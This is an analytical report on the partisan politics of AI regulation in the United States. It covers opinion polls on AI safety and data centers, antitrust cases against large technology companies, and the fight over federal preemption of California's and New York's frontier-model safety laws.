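State and local officials faced AI questions earlier, when neither party had a fixed position. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff surveyed state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022. Only 129 of the 7,355 they invited replied (about 2 percent), and those who did were probably more interested in AI than their colleagues. Nearly two thirds of the respondents said it was better to start regulating AI now than to wait, and the parties did not differ significantly.

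The Democrats and Republicans differed on the form regulation should take. Among the Democrats, 67 percent preferred formal government regulation, compared with 38 percent of the Republicans. Most of the other Republicans preferred looser government oversight, and only 8 percent chose self-regulation by industry, the approach Speaker Johnson would endorse in 2026.

Jacobson and colleagues also followed several state bills through debate. In 2019 Illinois lawmakers from both parties passed a bill that required employers to notify job applicants and get their consent before using AI to review video interviews. Two years later an amendment required some of these employers to report applicants' race and ethnicity, and a small group of Republicans voted no. In Idaho, a Republican sponsored a bill on the software that courts use to assess defendants before trial. The original text would have required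 proof that the software was free of bias. After he dropped that requirement and kept only the one to open the software to public inspection, the legislature passed the bill unanimously.

Colorado's experience suggests that witnesses can affect party support too. Its 2021 bill on insurers' use of AI set civil rights and consumer groups against the insurance industry, and it passed on a party-line vote. The next year a bill restricting facial recognition, backed by six academic witnesses, won more Republican support even though it was stricter in some ways. Jacobson and colleagues chose only bills that became law, so their cases can't show how often such compromises fail.

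These cases are relevant to frontier models because a duty to publish safety plans resembles the disclosure rules that both parties accepted and has little to do with race, the issue they have disagreed on longest. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) found a similar pattern among the public. Americans strongly supported accuracy and safety in AI systems, and their political ideology mattered more when they were asked whether AI should portray the world as it ought to be.

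In a survey of local officials in 2022 and 2023, Democrats supported AI regulation more strongly and consistently than Republicans, but Republican officials shifted toward majority support between the two years. If their views reflect those of Republicans more broadly, the party's national leaders were not following a trend within the party when they promised in 2024 to repeal Biden's executive order on AI.

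### Where the 82 and 77 percent come from

*The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) found that 82 percent of Democrats and 77 percent of Republicans want guardrails on AI. The institute, which researches the risks of advanced AI, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11, 2026. It recruited them through online panels that people choose to join, then weighted the answers to match the population.

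The question, printed in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), offered two approaches. Under "No regulation", developers would face no new rules, and users would be solely responsible for illegal activity. Under "Regulatory guardrails", developers would have to adopt safety measures against extreme risks, including the use of AI to make bioweapons and AI "evading human control". No regulation was chosen by 7 percent of Democrats and 9 percent of Republicans.

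The institute writes that it presented regulation with the counterargument attached, but this question mentioned no cost or drawback of guardrails. It also compared guardrails with a position that hardly any politician defends. The result shows that voters reject that position, but the current dispute in Washington is over whether testing should be voluntary or compulsory. When the institute asked about that, 70 percent of Democrats and 62 percent of Republicans wanted companies to submit their most advanced models for government review before release. These are better figures to cite, though the second question didn't mention any costs either.

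Other questions in the survey did give critics' arguments. One described the safety tests the federal government was already doing with AI companies, and included the argument that they might slow American AI and give officials too much influence. Support fell to 59 percent, with Republicans (65 percent) more favorable than Democrats (56 percent). When the institute asked about a formal review like the one for new drugs, 76 percent of Democrats supported it, compared with 64 percent of Republicans. Some Democrats may like government testing less when Trump is president, but the questions differ in several ways, so the reversal could have other causes.

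The institute calls partisan differences "negligible" and says that the widest gap in its study is 11 points, on export controls. But in its own topline results, 73 percent of Democrats and 56 percent of Republicans preferred a temporary ban on building more powerful AI to no regulation, a gap of 17 points. The five-point gap on guardrails may be due to chance, since the study included about 350 people from each party.

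The survey's highest numbers warrant the most caution. Some 84 percent of Democrats and 83 percent of Republicans agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. But people tend to agree with statements a pollster reads to them, and this one was hard to disagree with. In another question, the pollster told respondents that "there is a serious risk of losing control" before asking whether Congress should address it.

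Still, other pollsters have found large majorities for testing. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 89 percent of 1,690 adults supported independent review before deployment. If about a third of those adults were Republicans, at least roughly two thirds of the Republicans supported it, even if everyone who didn't was a Republican.

Voters' support for slowing AI development depends more on the alternative than on party. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters favored careful over rapid development, with Democrats favoring caution more than Republicans did. In April 2026, according to Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, most voters preferred stricter rules even if the United States lost its lead. The parties clearly differed, though more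 Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it. But when the AI Policy Institute offered guardrails as the alternative to a temporary ban, only 26 percent of Democrats and 18 percent of Republicans chose the ban. Sanders and Casar's proposed pause on advanced AI would start with weak support even among Democrats if voters were also offered a milder law.

### Party compared with age and use of AI

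The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania has better data for comparing party with other traits. It surveyed 1,320 adults in June and July 2026 from a panel that recruits people by random sampling, so nobody could volunteer for it. Its party groups include independents who lean toward a party. These are the percentages giving each answer:

| | Democrats / Republicans | Aged 18–29 / 65 and over | Never use AI / use it often |
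|---|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on the country will be negative | 41 / 36 | 47 / 30 | 54 / 29 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 80 / 58 | 74 / 70 | 71 / 63 |
| Oppose new data centers in their area | 69 / 54 | 70 / 57 | 64 / 60 |

Party is a weak predictor of whether a person expects AI to be bad for the country. Whether the person uses AI is a much better one, although the survey can't show whether using AI makes people like it or people who like it use it. Party matters most on regulation, but even there hardly anyone in either party thought that government had done too much (8 percent of Democrats and 9 percent of Republicans). The disagreement is between Democrats who want more regulation and the 31 percent of Republicans who think the present amount is about right.

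The figures on age are less reliable because surveys disagree. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, voters under 35 were the least worried age group, with 41 percent more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73 percent of those 65 and over. The surveys asked different questions, but not so different that one would expect the order of the age groups to reverse.

Party also predicts how people expect AI to affect jobs. Two thirds of Democrats and half of Republicans told Annenberg that AI would be bad for employment. Dolan (2026) reports in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* that Sophie Borwein and colleagues found a similar alignment when they surveyed about 6,000 adults in the United States and Canada. The researchers grouped people statistically by their pattern of answers and found four sets of beliefs about AI's economic effects. People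 who saw AI as a threat wanted rules to prevent job losses, while optimists preferred retraining, and these beliefs matched existing party loyalties.

It is unclear how much of the 22-point gap on regulation is about AI itself. Navigator Research's *Views of AI and data centers* found that 63 percent of Democrats and 59 percent of Republicans in December 2025 wanted more regulation to limit AI's potential harm to society. The Republican figure is almost the same as Annenberg's, but the Democratic one is 17 points lower. Opinion may have changed in the following six months, but a likelier explanation is that Annenberg asked whether "the government" had done too little, and Democrats in 2026 answered partly with Trump in mind.

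### Data centers

Heatmap's *Most Americans Want a National Data Center Moratorium* reports that 66 percent of Democrats and 55 percent of Republicans back a national halt to data center construction, while 19 percent of Democrats and 28 percent of Republicans oppose one. Heatmap is a climate and energy news outlet whose Pro service rates counties by how likely projects there are to face opposition. Its pollster, Embold Research, reached 4,118 registered voters by text message between May 15 and 28, 2026. The sample is large, so the 11-point gap in support between the parties is almost certainly not chance. But Heatmap did not print the exact question in its article, and other polls show that support depends heavily on what is asked.

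Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) reports that the advisory firm Milltown Partners also found more support than opposition for a moratorium, by 49 percent to 16. Yet 38 percent of its respondents would support a data center near their home and 34 percent would oppose one, whereas more than seven in ten of Heatmap's respondents opposed one. In *Do Americans Believe Banning Data Centers Will Lower Electricity Prices?*, from the center-left think tank Third Way, respondents split evenly on data centers. The option in favor included rules to reimburse communities for water and electricity, and 50 percent of Republicans and 37 percent of Democrats chose it.

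The AI Policy Institute tested in one survey whether voters' opposition to a local data center depends on the rules that come with it. Fifty-seven percent preferred no data center to one with no AI-specific rules, but only 38 percent preferred none when the center came with safety standards and help for displaced workers. The institute also reports that 72 percent of Democrats and 76 percent of Republicans accept a data center with guardrails, but those respondents could choose only between a regulated center and an unregulated one. When voters could choose to have no data center, 47 percent of all voters chose the regulated one.

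Annenberg's figures are the most reliable measure of change because Annenberg asked mostly the same people the same question twice. Between the spring and summer of 2026, opposition to local data centers rose from 57 to 69 percent among Democrats and from 39 to 54 percent among Republicans. The Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* (2026) describes a Politico poll in which opposition grew faster among Democrats, with 53 percent of Harris voters and 33 percent of Trump voters opposing a center within three miles. By August, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026), Heatmap found that opposition exceeded support by 43 points among Republicans and 75 points among Democrats.

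Republican voters turned against data centers during these months even though Trump was promoting them. Voters have less need of politicians' guidance on a data center because it would be near their homes and they fear it will raise their electricity bills, whereas few have any comparable experience of a frontier model.

### Why Congress has not followed the voters

One reason is that very few people vote on AI. Jain reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* on a survey of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine The Argument ran in late May and early June 2026. Twenty-seven percent thought AI would likely drive humanity extinct, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who expected extinction ranked other issues higher. A Republican senator can therefore vote against a safety bill that most of his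 voters like and lose almost none of them, but he could lose a primary if he quarrels with Trump.

Voice of the People's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026) lists AI, along with health costs and Social Security, among more than a dozen issues on which voters of both parties agree but Congress has not acted.

Another reason is that pollsters ask about aims, while lawmakers writing a bill have to decide who does the testing and what happens to a company that fails. Agreement can disappear at that stage. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 55 percent of Democrats and 49 percent of Republicans supported working with other countries on shared safety standards. But when Fox News asked voters in May 2026 to choose between coordinating with other countries on AI regulation and acting independently, six in ten Democrats chose coordination and six in ten Republicans chose independence.

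Voters who know little about a subject often take their opinion from politicians they trust, such as party leaders. Political scientists call this following a cue. Several surveys fit this account. According to the Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*, the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively rose from 54 percent in 2024, under Biden, to 74 percent in February 2026. Among Republicans, it fell from 70 percent to 61 percent. In March 2025, two months after Trump took office, Pew already found Republicans more likely than Democrats to trust the United States to regulate AI.

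Opinions of AI moved in the same direction. *Support for AI Development* (2024), which measures opinion daily, recorded higher support among Republicans than among Democrats from December 2024, the month after Trump's election. Axios (2026) reported in May that 44 percent of Republicans and 35 percent of Democrats viewed AI more favorably than a year earlier. These results do not prove that voters were following Trump, because technology executives allied themselves with him in the same months and Democrats may have been reacting to that.

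The party gap is far larger when a question names party leaders. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 73 percent of Democrats and 8 percent of Republicans said Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump. The center describes AI as relatively unpolarized because this 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight issues it tested. The gaps on immigration, inflation and the economy were 75 or 76 points. The 65-point gap on AI is still about three times the gap on whether government has regulated too little.

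### Experiments on political messages

Only an experiment can separate a leader's influence from everything else that changed after 2024. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues ran one in late 2024 with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, reported in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026). They randomly assigned each person to read an invented political statement about AI and automation, or none. An optimistic version promised new jobs and policies to promote the technology. A pessimistic version predicted job losses and promised to protect workers, and a balanced version combined the two.

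A short message can move opinion on AI slightly in either direction. A pessimistic statement raised the share of people who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, and a balanced one raised it by 4. An optimistic statement lowered it by 2.6.

The statements did not make people more active. About 45 percent of participants who had read no statement said they would sign a petition on the subject. Reading the optimistic or the balanced statement lowered that share by about three percentage points, and only about 3 percent of all participants went on to sign. The statements also tended to move people away from their earlier opinions, which reduced polarization. Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicians have had little to gain from making AI a political issue.

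However, the statements were about jobs and had no party label. Voters may react quite differently to learning that Trump opposes a bill than to reading an anonymous speech about robots.

*Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) comes closer to testing party loyalty. Its experiment tested whether people discount misconduct by their own side by telling some participants about deceptive uses of AI by Democratic candidates and others about deceptive uses by Republican candidates. In a group of 1,477 participants who strongly preferred Republicans to Democrats, about 41 percent supported stopping the development and use of powerful AI immediately "for the time being". That is a large share for such a drastic measure, but the experiment varied which party had misused AI, not which party wanted to regulate it.

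In a survey, the AI Policy Institute told respondents that White House officials were considering a formal safety review before the release of advanced models, and gave the arguments on both sides. Republicans supported the review, which their own party's White House was considering, by 66 percent to 18, and Democrats supported it by 64 to 24. This is only a rough test of party influence because, without a comparison group, it can't show how naming the White House affected the answers. A direct test would show everyone the same frontier safety bill and tell one random group that Trump supports it, another that Democratic leaders do, and a third nothing about who supports it.

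## What each party holds against the large technology companies

Google, Meta, Amazon and Apple have critics in both parties. The main complaints among Democrats are about monopoly, concentrated wealth, the collection of personal data and the treatment of workers, while those among Republicans are about censorship of conservatives, harm to children and disloyalty to the United States. These older complaints affect AI policy because some of the same companies build frontier models or fund the labs that do.

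### The complaints and their remedies

Democrats who object to monopoly argue that a company without serious competitors can charge more, pay less and buy any start-up that threatens it. *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* (Vaheesan, 2026) cites a House committee's count of more than 260 Google acquisitions between 2001 and 2020. These Democrats want the government to block such purchases, stop platforms from favoring their own products and, in some cases, break companies up.

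Democrats propose spreading the wealth through higher taxes or, on the party's left, public ownership of AI companies. They also want a national privacy law, which Congress has failed to pass for years, partly because the parties disagree about whether it should override state laws and let individuals sue. They would protect workers and shoppers by restricting the software that companies use to set pay and prices. Axios reported that Greg Casar has a bill on algorithmic pricing.

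Republican complaints about censorship grew stronger in late 2020 and early 2021, when Twitter blocked links to a New York Post story about Joe Biden's son, Facebook limited the story's spread, and both suspended Trump after the attack on the Capitol. By 2024 most Republicans thought major technology companies favored liberals, according to the Benton Institute's *Americans’ Views of Technology Companies*, which summarizes a Pew survey. That August, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote to House Republicans that Biden's officials had repeatedly pressured his company to remove posts about Covid-19. The letter is good evidence of government pressure but weaker evidence of bias within the company, because an unbiased platform could still remove conservative posts more often if they broke its rules more often.

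Republicans in Texas and Florida passed laws in 2021 to limit what platforms may take down. The Supreme Court sent both cases back to lower courts in 2024 and indicated that the First Amendment protects many of a platform's choices about what to show. Other Republicans want to repeal Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields platforms from most lawsuits over users' posts. Biden also called for repeal, because he thought platforms left too many falsehoods up. Repeal would probably serve his aim better than theirs, since a company that could be sued over a post would have more reason to delete it.

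Republicans favor age checks, parental controls and a duty of care to protect children, and many Democrats agree. The complaint that technology companies are disloyal to the United States is more particular to Republicans. In 2018 Google decided not to renew a Pentagon contract for analyzing drone video after its employees protested, and conservatives asked why it would not help its own country's military. To address disloyalty, Republicans favor export controls and limits on foreign ownership. In 2024 Congress ordered the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok or lose access to the American market. The House approved an early version of the law 352 to 65, and 50 of the 65 opponents were Democrats. Trump repeatedly put off enforcing the law in 2025, although he had tried to ban the app in 2020.

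### What each administration did in court

Antitrust cases are a good test of the parties' words because they last for years, so a new administration has to decide whether to continue the ones it inherits. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) share the work of enforcement. They have five major cases against the four companies:

| Case | Filed under | Position in late 2026 |
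|---|---|---|
| Google, search | Trump, October 2020 | Google lost in 2024; a judge refused a breakup in 2025; both sides are appealing |
| Meta | Trump, December 2020 | Meta won in November 2025; the FTC is appealing |
| Google, advertising technology | Biden, January 2023 | Google lost in April 2025; a judge refused a breakup in September 2026; Google is appealing |
| Amazon | Biden, September 2023 | Trial set for March 2027, though the date is in dispute |
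| Apple | Biden, March 2024 | No trial date; settlement talks reported |

Each president continued his predecessor's cases. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center quotes a summary of the parties' positions in which Democrats resist "a concentration of corporate power" while Republicans "cast doubt on any regulation of the AI industry". The summary describes their rhetoric on AI fairly well, but it is a poor guide to who sues technology companies.

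So far judges have done more than either party to prevent the companies from being broken up. In the search case, Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally protected its monopoly by paying phone makers and others to make its search engine the default. Apple alone received an estimated $20 billion in 2022, according to Vaheesan, whose employer, the Open Markets Institute, backed the government in court. Mehta refused to ban the payments, partly because he thought competition from AI had made Google's position less secure. He also refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser. MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reported that the government asked an appeals court in July 2026 to reverse his decision on the payments.

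In the advertising case, Judge Leonie Brinkema found that Google had forced publishers to use one of its tools in order to reach its advertising exchange. Trump's Justice Department asked her to break up Google's advertising business, but she declined, as ABC News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business* (2026) reported. Counting Meta's victory, the government had then failed in all three of its attempts to break up large technology companies, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*. Some on the right were pleased, including the libertarian magazine Reason, whose *Judge rejects Trump administration's plan to break up Google's ad business* (2026) objects to punishing a company "for building the best product".

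The two administrations differ more in their willingness to settle. Claims Journal's *Apple in Early Settlement Talks With DOJ Over Antitrust Case* (2026) reports that Trump's Justice Department has tried to settle many cases it inherited from Biden. Stanley Woodward, the official overseeing its antitrust work, thinks settlements save public money and help consumers sooner than trials would. AppleInsider's *Vocal developers dismayed at DOJ considering antitrust settlement with Apple* (2026) reports that by October, Epic Games, a longtime opponent of Apple, feared a deal that would deter nothing.

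Critics on the left suspect that the administration uses lawsuits to gain favors. In the American Economic Liberties Project's *FTC Appeal in Meta Case Should Serve to Uphold Antitrust Law* (2026), the antitrust campaigner Matt Stoller supported the FTC's appeal against Meta but hoped it was not "simply an attempt to extort concessions". He offered no proof of such a bargain, and the FTC's actions since then are some evidence against one. MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026) reported that the agency was still pursuing the appeal in October. In August the FTC joined 22 states in a suit that accuses Amazon of overcharging advertisers by more than $20 billion, according to Law360's *FTC, AGs Say Amazon Pocketed $20B With Fraudulent Auctions*.

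### Three technology bills

Congress has been less persistent than the agencies in acting against monopoly, the Democrats' main complaint about the companies. The Democrats' best chance of a new law was the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, by Amy Klobuchar and the Iowa Republican Chuck Grassley. It would have barred the largest platforms from favoring their own products over those of businesses that depend on them. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it 16 to 6 in January 2022, with five Republicans, including Josh Hawley and Ted Cruz, joining all 11 Democrats. Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic majority leader, never brought the bill to the floor. He said it lacked 60 votes, while its supporters wanted him to test that by holding a vote.

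Two years later, Republicans' wish to protect children conflicted with their fear of censorship, and Republican leaders held a bill back. The Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act, Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal's bill to give platforms a duty of care toward minors, 91 to 3 in July 2024, but House leaders did not hold a floor vote before that Congress ended. Speaker Johnson worried about the bill's effect on free speech. Some conservatives thought officials would use the duty of care to suppress opposition to abortion, for instance, and some liberals feared officials would use it to suppress material about gay and transgender people.

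The Take It Down Act avoided that conflict. It requires platforms to remove nonconsensual intimate images within 48 hours of a victim's request. The House approved it 409 to 2 in April 2025, with both votes against it coming from Republicans. The bill addressed a specific harm and had the support of Trump, his wife, Meta and several other large companies. The vote is therefore weak evidence of whether Congress would pass a law that the companies opposed.

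### The executives' alliance with Trump

Some of the industry's leaders moved toward Trump during the 2024 campaign. Elon Musk and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz endorsed him that July. At his inauguration in January 2025, Musk, Zuckerberg, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos and the chief executives of Google and Apple had prominent seats. Meta ended its American fact-checking program that month and agreed to pay $25 million to settle Trump's lawsuit over his suspension.

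The executives had plenty to gain from a friendly president, since the government was suing four of their companies and would decide on tariffs and AI rules. Some also sincerely disliked how Biden had treated their industry. *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) describes a "courting process" in which Trump gave up consumers' interests, and his own populist credentials, to please the companies. Its main example is his December 2025 order against state AI laws. The antitrust cases suggest the companies got less than they wanted.

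Populists in Trump's coalition resented the newcomers from the technology industry from the start. In December 2024, Steve Bannon and other supporters of immigration limits quarreled publicly with Musk over visas for skilled foreign workers, and Trump sided with Musk. The two camps later disagreed over state AI laws and data centers. Friendship with Trump has also been unreliable. He and Musk fell out in June 2025.

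The alliance also changed Democrats' incentives. The party had longtime friends and donors in Silicon Valley who disliked its antitrust policy. In the summer of 2024 one of them, the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, publicly urged Kamala Harris to replace Lina Khan, Biden's FTC chair. JD Vance, soon to be Trump's running mate, had praised Khan a few months earlier. After the election, attacking technology billionaires also meant attacking Trump's allies. Biden warned of a "tech-industrial complex" in his farewell address in January 2025.

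Not every Democrat followed him. Consultants and advocates told Axios in January 2026 that some Democrats feared losing even more of Silicon Valley's support. Ro Khanna, who represents part of the region and may run for president, has angered technology leaders in his district, and his spokesperson stressed his talks with labor leaders. But when Jeffries gave Khanna the senior Democratic post on the House China committee, one advocate said the choice "could be a big win for Nvidia". Mark Warner of Virginia opened his re-election campaign with an advertisement that combined worry about jobs with a promise that innovation could give everyone "a fair shot".

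### What voters think of the companies

In a July 2026 YouGov survey, 71 percent of adults said large technology companies and their chief executives had too much power. Using existing antitrust law against them had the support of 68 percent, while 3 percent were opposed. The survey was done for the Little Tech Association, a group of smaller companies that want checks on the larger ones. Axios' *Americans say large tech companies have too much power* (2026) reports that the results cut across political lines but gives no figures by party.

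Polls that separate results by party show more hostility among Democrats. Gallup's *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low* reports that Republicans had more confidence in large technology companies than Democrats did in June 2026, while overall confidence fell to a record low of 20 percent. The Washington Times (2026) describes another annual poll, by Axios and Harris. In 2024, the parties had similar views of AI companies, but two years later Republicans' opinions had improved and Democrats had almost no favorable views left.

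Republicans were earlier the harsher critics, at least of social media. In a February 2024 Pew survey, 84 percent of Republicans and 74 percent of Democrats said social media companies had too much political power, as The Blaze's *78% of Americans believe social media companies wield too much power* reports. Since the questions differ, nobody can calculate how far Republicans have softened, but Trump's alliance with the executives would help explain a change.

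Republicans also distrust the government, which would have to restrain the companies. When Gallup asked for the biggest threat to the country's future, 77 percent of Republicans named big government and 56 percent of Democrats named big business. In another version of the question that included "Big Tech" as a choice, 45 percent of all adults chose government, 32 percent technology companies and 20 percent business, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Americans View Big Tech Proliferation As ‘Threat To Human Flourishing’ In US*. In June, Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* reported that 52 percent chose Big Tech and 47 percent big government, with Republicans split, but Fox offered only those two choices. If everyone who told Gallup "business" had chosen technology instead, Gallup's result would have been 52 to 45 for technology, so the polls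 conflict less than it appears from their headlines.

The Fox poll shows a real change over time, because in 2019 voters had chosen government by 58 percent to 35.

### Whether this hostility helps laws on catastrophic risk

Supporters of such laws could draw on an existing coalition. Hawley, Blumenthal and Klobuchar worked against the large platforms before they took up AI, and they know how to write a bill with the other party. But their earlier allies have not always joined them on AI. Cruz voted for the 2022 competition bill in committee, then wrote the SANDBOX Act, while Ted Lieu, whom groups on the left consider too friendly to the industry, proposed the kill switch.

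Distrust of the companies weakens the case for letting them police themselves. In the YouGov survey, fewer than one in five adults trusted large technology companies to manage AI, but nearly half trusted none of the institutions listed, which included Congress and the Trump administration. These respondents may reject self-regulation without wanting a federal agency in its place. They might prefer an independent audit to a licence from officials they also distrust. In such an audit, an outside body with access to the evidence examines a developer's safety claims.

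Older grievances can also draw attention away from rarer dangers. In July 2025 Trump signed an order to keep "woke AI" out of the federal government by requiring agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and politically neutral. The order applies the complaint about censorship to chatbots, but it would not stop a model from helping someone make a weapon. The same complaint could turn Republicans against safety testing if they thought officials would use the tests to control models' answers. For Democrats, prices and data centers are easier to campaign on than loss of control over AI.

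It is harder to establish whether such issues displace safety bills. Congress passed the Take It Down Act without voting on the main frontier bills, but it might have neglected those bills anyway, because they are more complicated and more companies oppose them. Hawley is a counterexample, since he went from children's safety to investigating OpenAI's security breach.

Breaking up the large technology companies could make AI more dangerous if it left more developers racing each other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each company has a 90 percent chance of keeping a promise to delay a risky model, whatever the others do. The chance that every company keeps its promise would be 81 percent with two companies, 59 percent with five, and 35 percent with ten. If a law required the delay instead, regulators would still have to watch all of these companies, and more of them would be short of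 money for safety work.

The breakups the government has sought concerned a browser, advertising tools, Instagram and WhatsApp, and none would split an AI laboratory. Losing part of its advertising business might even slow Google's AI work by leaving it less money to spend. Judges' milder orders are more likely to speed up competition in AI. Mehta barred Google from exclusive deals to distribute its Gemini chatbot and ordered it to share some search data with competitors, which could include AI companies. Large companies also have more power to defeat a safety law, so a less concentrated industry could be easier to regulate, though it could also be harder to coordinate.

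Antitrust law may also discourage laboratories from cooperating on safety. It treats sharing information about dangerous behavior in models more leniently than agreeing to withhold a product, but a good motive does not make an agreement legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding because, it said, low bids led to unsafe buildings. The Court held that the society could not defend the ban by arguing that competition itself was dangerous, which is close to what laboratories would argue if they agreed to pause. Enforcers have reason to be suspicious of such agreements, since in 1969 the Justice Department accused the large American carmakers of conspiring to delay equipment that would reduce pollution.

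None of the five cases against the technology companies concerns cooperation on safety, so it is unclear how much antitrust law deters the laboratories from cooperating in practice. Congress could remove the doubt by requiring a pause itself, since companies obeying a statute would not need an agreement with their rivals. Or it could exempt a narrow kind of cooperation, as it did in 2015 for companies that share information about cyberattacks. An exemption would be awkward for the companies' fiercest critics, because Democrats who want to break up Google would have to vote to let it make agreements with OpenAI, and Republicans would have to answer David Sacks's charge that they were licensing a cartel.

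## Whether federal law should override state AI laws

California and New York have passed laws on what frontier developers must do before releasing a model, but Congress has not. California's law is in force and New York's takes effect in January 2027. Since May 2025, Trump and Republican leaders have repeatedly tried to override state AI laws. By June 2026 a few Democrats were willing to accept a limited override in exchange for federal safety rules.

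### One duty under two designs

Suppose a state requires frontier developers to report a dangerous incident within three days, and Congress then passes a law that allows 15. On March 1, a developer discovers that someone has stolen one of its models. If the federal law replaces state law, the developer can wait until March 16, and the state can't fine it for missing the earlier deadline. If the federal law only sets a minimum standard, the developer must still report to the state by March 4. In a state with no such rule, the developer would have 15 days to report under either design.

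A floor also lets a strict state influence the rest of the country, because frontier developers usually release the same model everywhere. If one large state required an audit before release, a developer would be unlikely to build a second, unaudited version for the other 49, so people in all 50 states would wait for the audit. Opponents of state laws object that this lets one state govern the others, while supporters consider it the best thing about state laws.

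### California, New York and Texas

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It concerns disasters in which a frontier model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. A large developer must publish a safety plan and report any critical safety incident to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. It must also send the office regular summaries of the risks from models it uses only internally. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation. Employers may not punish workers who warn of a catastrophic danger.

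The law sets no standard for how safe a model must be, so a company that published a weak plan and followed it would comply. Journalists and researchers could at least see that the plan was weak.

New York legislators passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. As passed, it would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of mass casualties. Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, signed it that December after legislators agreed to amend it to resemble California's law. The amendments removed the ban but kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with California's usual 15 days.

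The New York Senate passed the RAISE Act 58 to 1, and the Assembly passed it 119 to 22. Democrats held 41 seats in the Senate and 103 in the Assembly, so at least 17 Republican senators and 16 Republican Assembly members must have voted for it. In California, the Senate's final vote on SB 53 was 29 to 8. Democrats held 30 seats there and Republicans held 10, so the total is consistent with a nearly complete party split but doesn't prove one. New York's Republicans could not have stopped the RAISE Act, so their votes are weaker evidence than a majority's would be. Still, they voted for the stricter version and evidently did not regard safety duties for frontier developers as a purely Democratic cause.

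Republican-controlled Texas also has an AI law, the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect in January 2026 (Orrick, *AI Law Center*, 2025). The act forbids people to build or use AI for certain purposes, such as encouraging suicide or producing sexual images of children. Because the act depends on the developer's intent, it would not cover a company whose model accidentally helped a terrorist. It also does not require frontier developers to plan for a catastrophe.

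### The ten-year ban and the 99 to 1 vote

The first attempt at an override would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The House Commerce Committee approved it in May 2025, according to Privacy Daily's *House Commerce Passes AI Moratorium Text Despite Mounting State Opposition* (2025). States could not have enforced SB 53 or the RAISE Act until 2035, and the proposal included no federal rules to replace state laws.

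Democratic state legislators formally objected the same week. Forty attorneys general from both parties also opposed the ban, as did 17 Republican governors, who defended their states' right to protect their residents.

The House passed the ban on May 22 by 215 votes to 214, with every Democrat opposed. But the ban was one clause in a budget bill that also covered taxes, health care and immigration, so the vote is almost useless as a measure of members' views on AI. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, voted for the bill and later said she hadn't known about the clause and would have voted no.

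In the Senate, Ted Cruz tied the ban to federal broadband money, because a budget bill may contain only measures that affect the budget. He and Marsha Blackburn agreed on a five-year version with exceptions for child safety and for performers' control of their own voices and likenesses, but Blackburn soon withdrew her support. Early on July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment from her and the Democrat Maria Cantwell to remove the ban. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it.

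The law firm Proskauer cites this vote as the strongest evidence that broad preemption will be hard to enact. But senators agreed about state laws much less than the margin suggests, because even Cruz voted to remove the ban. He had probably lost his majority once Blackburn turned against it, and voting for a doomed provision would only have given his opponents something to use against him. He had not changed his mind about state laws. In September, Roll Call (2025) reported that one of the five "pillars" of his new AI plan was to "prevent burdensome state AI regulations".

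Blackburn, by contrast, objected to blocking state protections, especially those for children, before Congress had passed its own. In March 2026 she released a draft of the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, which would override any state law that conflicts with it. Cantwell also supports a uniform federal standard, as long as it is strong enough. The ban's author and the two senators who led its removal can therefore all accept some kind of override, but they disagree about what Congress should offer in return.

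Other senators defended states' rights in general or wanted stricter regulation of AI companies. The Senate has not voted on a milder override when the outcome was in doubt. Such a vote would show how large each group is.

### The defense bill and Trump's order

In November 2025, Republican lawmakers again promoted language to stop states from enforcing their AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). House leaders hoped to put it in the annual defense bill. On social media, Trump demanded "one Federal Standard." Democrats opposed the idea because Congress had no federal protections to offer, while Republican critics, including Josh Hawley and Ron DeSantis, saw it as a gift to the technology companies. By early December, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise had conceded that the defense bill was the wrong place for it. The proposal failed without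 a vote in Congress.

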